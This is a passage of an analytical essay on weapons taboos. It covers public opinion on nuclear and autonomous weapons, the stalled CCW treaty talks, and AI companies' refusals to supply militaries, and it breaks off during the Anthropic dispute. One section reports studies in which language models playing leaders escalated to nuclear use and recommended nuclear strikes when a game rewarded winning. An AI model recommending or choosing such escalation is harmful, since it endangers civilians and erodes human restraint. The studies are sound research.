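Survey experiments can vary the benefit of breaking a taboo while keeping everything else the same. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), the political scientists Press, Sagan and Valentino asked a national sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. The share rose to roughly 40% when the conventional attack had a 70% chance, and to about half when it had a 45% chance.

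Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave nearly 800 Americans a version of President Truman's choice in 1945. In their scenario, Iran has attacked the United States, and winning the ground war would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. Sagan said in a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson (2017) that 60% supported the strike if it killed 100,000 civilians, and almost 60% did if it killed 2 million.

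Those figures measure approval of a decision the government has already made. When respondents had to choose between the nuclear strike and the ground war themselves, about 56% preferred the strike if it killed 100,000 people and 48% if it killed 2 million. About two-thirds preferred an equally deadly conventional bombing to the ground war, so the word "nuclear" did deter some people. Attitudes had also changed since 1945. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* cites a poll from that year in which 53.5% supported dropping both bombs on Japan, and another 22.7% wished the United States had dropped more.

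In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults and varied the number of soldiers at risk from 100 to 40,000. As the number rose, even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of a strike. But 100 expected American deaths were enough to produce significant support for killing 2 million Iranians. Support was lower when the scenario included only political tension and public opposition to the war.

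People's willingness to accept a nuclear strike also depends on the alternatives they are shown. After respondents had chosen between the ground war and one nuclear strike, Slovic and colleagues showed them both strikes side by side, one killing 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. Some people who had rejected the smaller strike now accepted it as a lesser evil. Military staffs usually present leaders with several options, so including an extreme plan that nobody intends to use could make a less deadly but still terrible one look moderate.

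Other experiments have found a more durable aversion. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) showed 1,046 Americans pairs of military strikes that differed at random in weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Civilian deaths influenced their choices most. But when deaths and chance of success were equal, respondents preferred cyberattacks, then conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often supported a less effective or deadlier attack if it avoided a weapon they disliked.

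These results are compatible. Many people dislike nuclear weapons as such, but they will set that dislike aside for a large enough benefit. In the two-country game, this corresponds to a stigma, c, that is above zero but too low to make restraint the dominant strategy. A taboo in the strict sense would keep the share choosing the nuclear strike low even when that strike worked much better than the alternative.

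Tannenwald's account also predicts that foreigners would condemn a nuclear attack. In 1950, a major US policy paper warned that Western Europeans would doubt the justice of a nuclear war more than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) tested the prediction with surveys in the United States and India, and reported in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of respondents supported a nuclear attack even when another country carried it out. Support was no lower when the attacker was an ally or partner than when it was the respondent's own government. However, none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear escalation.

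Years of nuclear threats do not seem to have changed Russian opinion much. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports an experiment which found that Russian attitudes to nuclear use against NATO countries had remained stable after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Killer robots and what rivals do

Opposition to autonomous weapons shows a similar pattern, although people have had far less time to form a view of them. A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed these weapons, as did most of the military personnel in the sample. Campaigners welcomed such results because the law of war includes the "public conscience" as a standard for cases that treaties do not cover.

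Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested in an experiment how firm that opposition was. Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if the weapons would protect American troops. In a 2018 poll cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), only 30% supported developing AI for warfare, but 45% did if adversaries were developing it.

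Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) criticised Horowitz's approach. A survey that gives people a reason to support a weapon will tend to raise support for it, so the result is weak evidence of what they believe unprompted. The experiment is still a fair guide to a real debate, because a government that wanted the weapons would give the public the same reasons.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka examined why Americans oppose autonomous drones. They told respondents about the risk of accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, or the indignity of letting a machine kill people. Respondents disliked autonomous drones, but many became more willing to accept them if they were less likely than remotely piloted ones to hit the wrong target. People who object because of errors may stop objecting as the technology improves, but an objection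 based on dignity would still apply to a perfectly accurate weapon. A lasting taboo therefore depends on people believing that a machine should not decide to kill, even when it would do so more carefully than a soldier.

The shift in response to rivals is a bigger problem for campaigners, because the 2018 poll suggests that some of the stigma on military AI disappears once a rival races, as in one version of the game. But support was still only 45%, so much of the public did not treat a rival's programme as a sufficient excuse.

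### What public answers say about leaders

The people answering these online surveys are not at war and do not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the best-known experiments use invented scenarios without real political stakes. The scenarios also include more certainty about the outcome than any general could offer. Respondents to the Iran survey read that the bomb will shorten the war and save the soldiers' lives, and they do not have to consider what might happen afterwards.

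A survey also cannot easily detect a taboo's main effect, which is to keep people from thinking of an act as an option. A researcher who asks someone to choose between a ground war and a nuclear strike has already presented the strike as an option. An official who would never have proposed it might still choose it in the survey.

Leaders may be more cautious than the people who elect them. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of 26 war games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) found substantial differences between the views of British members of parliament and those of ordinary citizens, so polling the public is a poor substitute for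 polling politicians.

Public opinion can still influence politicians. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, gave British parliamentarians and American and British government employees different information about public support for a nuclear strike. In one scenario Iran had used chemical weapons, and in another North Korea had already launched a nuclear attack. High public support made participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first. The effect was weaker when the enemy had already used them.

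The surveys are therefore better evidence of what the public would tolerate than of what a leader would do. They suggest that an American president who used nuclear weapons to save many soldiers might face less outrage at home than the word "taboo" implies. If so, restraint depends heavily on what a few officials and their advisers believe. Those officials may soon get some of their advice from AI.

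### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had the language models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strikes on the enemy's homeland.

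Games ended in all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, which the game escalated under an accident rule that sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

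The rules help to explain these results. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so conceding usually moved a side closer to defeat. The winner faced no penalty for destroyed cities or for losing the support of voters or allies. The models' instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The games therefore show that the taboo did not override a strong incentive to escalate, but they cannot show how often the same models would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. With only 21 games and no human players for comparison, the 95% figure is hard to interpret.

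In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models each advised a country on the final move of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. Five models recommended launching in most runs of every situation, including when their side was already certain to win.

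The others were more hesitant, and the language of the prompt strongly affected some of them. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Further tests suggested that the language of the model's written reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Given the same English prompt, the model launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese.

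Moral words appeared more often in the Japanese reasoning, although the prompt contained none. In English, 1 of the 13 runs with moral words in the reasoning ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries more of the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That is plausible but untested, and it would not explain why French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when victory was certain.

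A much larger study found far more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threatening to use them was more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

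GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results:

| Study | The model's task | What favoured nuclear use | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Lead a country through a crisis lasting up to 40 turns | Escalation won territory | In 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move of a board game | A launch guaranteed victory | In 93–100% of runs, depending on language and situation |
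| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options for a government | No score or winner | In under 2% of answers |

The units differ, since one game contains many decisions, but that alone cannot explain such a gap. The model seems to reproduce something like the human norm when a question resembles a request for policy advice, but not when it resembles a game to win. A military user could unintentionally make it stop doing so, for instance by telling it that defeat is unacceptable.

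A model's answers would not be reliable even with the wording fixed. Jensen and colleagues put each question to the models five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. Averaged across models, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The study had no human comparison group, so nobody knows whether experts would have recommended either less often.

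Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of any decision to launch, but those humans can still receive bad advice. Among people, a taboo works partly because nobody suggests the forbidden act. A program that lists a nuclear threat among the reasonable options in one crisis out of ten could weaken the taboo, even if the president rejects the suggestion each time.

### Technologies people have given up

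The record also includes technologies other than weapons. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that states and scientists have held back from promising technologies more often than people assume. The research group AI Impacts has looked for "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people declined to pursue despite large apparent benefits. Its case studies include nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

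Those vaccine trials are a good example of a norm that meant forgoing a large benefit. In 2020 tens of thousands of people offered to catch Covid-19 so that scientists could test vaccines faster. Regulators and ethicists hesitated, and the first such study, in Britain, began only in 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, perhaps quite cheaply. But in 2021 Harvard scientists called off a balloon flight in Sweden that would only have tested equipment, after Indigenous and environmental groups objected. The university later ended the project.

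In both cases, people gave up benefits that might have been large. But no government believed it would lose a war by waiting, and the gains would have gone mostly to the public. By contrast, a company or army that holds back on AI may see a particular rival take what it gave up.

The norm against creating gene-edited babies comes closer to a true taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived this violation, whereas Tannenwald says a single use might destroy the nuclear taboo. The gene-editing norm also forbids only one act, leaving the rest of the field free to grow, and whoever commits that act is easy to identify.

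Lists of abandoned technologies are hard to interpret because they are all incomplete. Suppose that 100 technologies once looked tempting, and that people adopted 80 and gave up 20. Historians would know about all 80 adopted technologies but perhaps only 5 of the others, because the rest left too few records. They would then find restraint in 5 of 85 known cases, or about 6%, when the true rate was 20%. Military secrecy makes the undercount worse, since a government may never reveal what it chose not to build.

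A different bias makes restraint look more common than it is, because researchers searching for examples of it may count projects that failed for ordinary reasons. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered bomber in 1961 after spending about a billion dollars on it, and in 1964 it cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radiation along its path. Long-range ballistic missiles could do the same job better, so the country lost little by giving up these projects. Not every country has given up such weapons, as Russia has since built and tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

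A fair test would compare technologies that faced moral opposition with others that did not but looked about equally valuable when people had to decide whether to pursue them. Nobody has assembled such a set, and it would probably contain few technologies that looked as useful as AI does now. AI as a whole already earns money and appeals to armies, companies and ordinary users alike, which was never true of nuclear-powered bombers or geoengineering.

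## Have states accepted limits on military AI?

States have accepted almost no new binding limits on military AI, but some proposed taboos have much more support than others. A taboo on all military AI would cover weapons as well as software that plans supply routes or sorts satellite images. No major government wants such a taboo, and those who refuse all military work are mostly individual engineers and a few companies.

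A narrower taboo would cover weapons that choose human targets without meaningful human control. Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that a person understands what the weapon is likely to hit and can limit or stop the attack. The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, want a treaty on such weapons. Both would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the operator cannot predict, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). In a joint statement in August, quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, they called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line".

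By mid-November 2026 campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it, according to JURIST. The United States, Russia and Israel were reluctant. China says it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but a 2022 Chinese paper defined them so narrowly that few armies would want one. The definition covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could stop them once launched.

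The nuclear powers most readily accept a taboo on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will keep that decision. They give up little by saying so, because few leaders would want to let AI decide.

### The case for banning autonomous weapons

Supporters of a ban argue that letting software decide whom to kill violates human dignity, because the software only matches sensor data to a profile and cannot recognise a person or show mercy. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR for *Killer robots* (2026) that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Critics answer that an artillery shell doesn't recognise its victims either, and that a frightened or vengeful soldier may show them no respect. A government fighting off an invasion may also decide it is too risky to act on the dignity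 argument.

The argument about accountability is more practical. If an autonomous drone mistakes a wedding party for a military convoy, a court would normally need evidence of intent, or something close to it, to convict the commander of a war crime. The commander can say that the drone had passed its tests. The programmers knew nothing about the attack, and a court can't try a drone. Opponents of a ban reply, correctly, that the state remains responsible and may have to pay compensation, but this gives individuals little reason to be careful.

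Supporters also fear escalation, because two armies' systems could react to each other faster than people could intervene, and a faulty sensor might start a battle that neither government wanted. But losing machines can be easier to tolerate than losing people. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. There is little evidence either way about fully autonomous forces, because no two armies have yet fought each other with them.

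Finally, autonomous drones could let a handful of people carry out a mass killing. An attack with 10,000 remotely piloted drones might need thousands of pilots, some of whom could refuse or warn somebody. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons. Criminals would ignore a treaty, but a treaty could stop arms companies from mass-producing weapons that criminals might later buy or steal.

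### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban expect autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people. At a meeting in September, Russia's delegation said such weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But even if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes per attack, they may make more over a whole war if they lead armies to attack more often. Suppose that pilots hit the wrong target in 5% of attacks and autonomous drones in only 2%. An army that makes 1,000 attacks with pilots hits 50 wrong targets, but if cheap autonomous drones let it make 10,000 attacks, it hits 200.

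Speed is another argument against a ban. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would react too slowly. This is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC's proposal would still allow weapons that attack only objects, under restrictions. Jamming is a stronger objection to that proposal. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and pilots, and a drone that can find its own target can carry on without one. An army that gave up such drones could lose battles.

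Opponents also say the existing law of war is enough. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. A drone that can't tell a soldier from a farmer is already unlawful in most places. But the law has no explicit rule about how much of the decision to attack a person must make. If a drone could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, whether to ban it would depend mainly on the arguments about dignity, accountability and escalation.

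### What the experts agreed before the conference

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 a group of government experts agreed on 11 guiding principles. In 2021 the members "stopped short of launching negotiations" (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’*, 2021). In 2023 they told the experts to draft the elements of an agreement but left open whether it would be binding.

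The experts' draft, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined autonomous weapons much as the 2015 open letter had. It would ban their use if their effects could not be anticipated and limited, or if they could not otherwise comply with the law of war. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, and make sure people can switch the weapon off in time.

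The draft would have clarified the law more than changed it, because the law already forbids armies to use indiscriminate weapons. It also left out the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. Its closest provision recommended that states restrict these weapons to military objects.

In September 2026 the experts adopted a weaker version by consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped. France listed some of the missing subjects, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The United States praised the agreed definition and the passages on human judgement.

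Support for a treaty had been growing. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft. By August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. NPR reported that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then suggested spending five years on optional guidelines.

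*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said about closed meetings.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet; a clear majority supported it |
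| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol" | Possibly both the negotiations and the treaty |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | Much of the expectation of new rules |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The promise of a protocol |
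| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any wording about binding force |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

States can "elaborate" almost any document, and an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of suggestions. Without the words "prohibitions and restrictions", the instrument need not forbid anything. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write it. States will then decide, again by consensus, whether to make it binding, so Russia or the United States could still block a treaty.

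Løvold reports that Russia objected to the deleted words and that its chief delegate claimed to have no instructions allowing any negotiations. This is believable because Russia said at the official meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The American role is harder to judge. The United States wanted voluntary rules, but because Russia was already refusing to negotiate, the Americans never had to show whether they would have blocked the text alone.

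ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also describes a softened agreement with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the agreement a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

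### What consensus does to a majority norm

Under a consensus rule, the states that want a treaty keep making concessions until the most reluctant state agrees. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. States don't decide independently, but the calculation shows why a text can fail even when a large majority supports it.

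The norm looks stronger outside the CCW. In 2023, 164 states backed the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC, well above the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink identified as a norm's tipping point. But the resolution only expressed concern and asked for a report, so supporting it committed states to very little. Critical states have not accepted the norm either. Russia voted against the 2023 resolution, and the United States, which supported such resolutions in 2023 and 2024, voted against one in 2025.

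Some governments also object to the stigma itself. According to the United Nations transcript, India told the September meeting that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided". This directly challenges any taboo, because it concerns how people should regard the technology as well as what a treaty should contain.

The majority could now negotiate elsewhere. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to start talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. States adopted the treaty the next year, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks on autonomous weapons between forums. A treaty written without the main military powers could set a clear standard for other states but would not directly restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons.

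### What worked for blinding lasers and landmines

The CCW has produced a ban before, adopting a protocol in October 1995 against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company was already marketing a laser that could damage eyes, and the American army had been developing one. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its mind that year. Armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Soldiers could also easily imagine being blinded themselves.

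The campaign to ban landmines succeeded outside the CCW. In 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then challenged willing states to sign a separate treaty by the end of 1997, which they did in Ottawa. Parties to that treaty have since destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. After the CCW failed to start negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, compared the situation to the one that had led to the landmine treaty.

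That treaty has recently lost members, though most have stayed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland and Poland early in 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation. All six border Russia, which never joined and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. The five that left gave formal notice and explained themselves, much as the United States had in the 1990s, so the norm still influenced them. But the stigma that had deterred them in peacetime was no longer enough once they feared an invasion.

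Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, argue that a norm spreads more easily if important states can accept it, others can verify compliance and somebody can enforce it. Norms on autonomous weapons meet the first two conditions less well than norms on lasers and mines.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons that target people |
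|---|---|---|---|
| **Could armies do without them?** | Easily | Usually, but states near Russia now doubt it | With difficulty where jamming cuts off pilots |
| **Did the major powers accept a ban?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Is a violation easy to define?** | Yes, a weapon designed to blind | Yes, a mine that a person sets off | No, because states disagree about human control |
| **Can outsiders recognise a violation?** | Often, from the device or the injuries | Usually, because mines stay in the ground | Rarely, because the software leaves few visible traces |
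| **Had people seen the harm?** | Hardly | Yes, in thousands of victims a year | In only a few disputed cases |

States could ban blinding lasers before there were many victims because the weapons had little military value, and they could begin a landmine ban without the major powers because the harm from mines was visible. Autonomous weapons have neither of these advantages.

Checking compliance may be the hardest part of limiting military AI. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) know of no test for AI comparable to the sensors that identified banned missiles under the 1987 American-Soviet treaty. The owner of a remotely piloted drone could install software that chooses targets hours after an inspector had examined it. Governments might instead agree to keep records of each attack and show them to investigators, but those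 records could reveal how the weapon works.

### The nuclear promise and the voluntary declarations

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had not said this jointly before. The promise is useful because it names a specific act and applies to both sides, but it has no enforcement or inspections, and Russia did not join it.

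It also covers only the decision to launch. In 2022 the United States had made a much broader promise, to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. Fujimoto and Benz describe American plans to connect nuclear command to a wider military network in which AI would help organise and analyse incoming information. A president could therefore make the final decision on the basis of a false warning from software. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A promise about the launch decision alone would not require a person to check such warnings.

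In late 2025 more than 110 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Even if an American government accepts human control as its own policy, it may refuse to let other countries define what that policy requires.

In 2023, the United States tried a looser approach with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states promise measures such as legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also included a call for states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the United States removed it before other states signed up.

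Critics of the declaration complain that it never defines "responsible" AI, according to Sweijs and Romansky. They also warn of "norm signalling", in which states endorse a norm for the sake of their reputation but change nothing. The declaration could still help, since an officer can point to it when asking for more tests. But it leaves states free to build any weapon that existing law allows, so it is a set of good practices and far from a taboo. Even this kind of agreement has become harder to reach. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a statement on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

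### When practice makes the norm

All these efforts assume that states make norms by discussing them. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that armies also make norms through what they do. Engineers design a weapon, officers write procedures for it and soldiers get used to it. Over time they come to regard that way of using it as appropriate, even though no diplomat agreed to it. Armies may therefore have settled how much human control is enough by the time governments discuss it.

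For example, air defence systems such as the American Patriot track aircraft and recommend or fire missiles, often leaving the crew only seconds to object. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the crews had learned to trust the software. The army improved the system and kept using it, and most states never treated such limited human control as a moral problem. Bode has argued that decades of this practice lowered the standard for what counts as control.

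The war in Ukraine may be doing the same for attacks on people. Once a pilot has chosen a target, many drones there can follow it on their own for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. Letting a drone search a small area for a target is a modest technical step from there, as is then widening the area. Each change helps soldiers solve an urgent problem, and nobody has to decide in principle that machines may choose whom to kill.

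Human control can also weaken when a person still approves every attack but has little time to judge each one. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target in Gaza that a program called Lavender had marked. The Israeli military denied relying on such a system to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently.

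Not every drone attack is evidence of a permissive norm. The UN attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, but NPR notes that humans still control such weapons remotely. ABC News reported that activists told the Associated Press that drones capable of striking independently had appeared in only a few places. Secret use also influences other armies less, because they can't copy or approve of something they don't know about.

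Using a weapon can also provoke a backlash against it, as gas warfare did in the 1920s. But most generals could do without gas, whereas armies that come to depend on autonomous drones will have officers, manufacturers and allies who want to keep them. Bode and Huelss's argument is therefore a reason for campaigners to act quickly, though it doesn't show that they have already lost.

Governments still say that humans are in control, which suggests that the norm has some force. In September, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, a government could keep its promise of human control while leaving fewer and fewer decisions to its soldiers.

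## Can AI companies keep their models out of weapons by refusing to supply them?

Armed forces get their most capable AI models from a handful of companies. If all of those companies refused to supply models for weapons that choose their own targets, an army would have to build its own models or go without, even without a treaty. So far, refusals have delayed armed forces somewhat but have not stopped them. Most companies that promised to stay out of weapons or war later loosened that promise. When Anthropic insisted on two limits in 2026, the US government blacklisted it and turned to its rivals.

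### How a supplier's refusal could work

Drug companies have refused to supply drugs for American executions. In 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of an anaesthetic used in lethal injections, stopped producing it, and by 2016 more than 20 companies had barred prisons from using their drugs to execute people. Several states had to postpone executions. Others found secret suppliers or switched drugs, and in 2024 Alabama executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas.

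Refusal works best when there are few suppliers, since an army needs only one willing seller. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each company had an 80% chance of refusing a particular use, and they decided independently, all four would refuse only about 41% of the time. In practice the companies watch each other, so one refusal may encourage a second, but it also leaves more business for whoever agrees. A formal pact to refuse might break competition law, so the companies would probably have to rely on a norm.

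Companies also need reasons not to give in. A public promise exposes a company to stigma if it backs down, and engineers who are hard to replace can threaten to leave. Finally, the state has to accept the refusal. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, an American president can make companies put defence orders first, and governments have other ways to punish companies that refuse.

### Promises that did not last

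The first big test of refusal came at Google, which began working in 2017 on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it remained willing to do other work for armed forces.

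Palantir and other contractors took over Google's work on Maven, and in February 2024 American forces used the system to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Google's employees also lost influence. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 of them after protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its weapons pledge. Two of its executives defended the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

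OpenAI and Meta had already loosened their rules. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use without announcing it, and by the end of 2024 it was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. Meta opened Llama, its family of open-weight models, to American defence agencies.

| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2018: no weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people | February 2025: no list of banned uses, but a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law |
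| OpenAI | Until January 2024: no "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | January 2024: no general military ban, but users may not "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta | Llama's terms forbid "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | November 2024: the same terms, with an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors |
| Anthropic | 2025: several limits on US military use | February 2026: only "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" remain off limits |

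The companies had their own reasons for these changes, including the war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China. But each change also made it harder for the remaining companies to keep refusing, because a company that refuses alone loses business without depriving the army of much.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had never objected to military work in general. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 its terms for these agencies allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every remaining limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept the two in the table.

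In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" even where it was legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

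Only Anthropic's refusal on surveillance resembles a taboo. Its refusal on weapons would lapse once the models were good enough, and the company had offered to help the department make them more reliable.

The department's main objection was about control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company for an exception in real time. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic later told the department it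 did not object to that use.

### What the government and the rivals did

On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, the department would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

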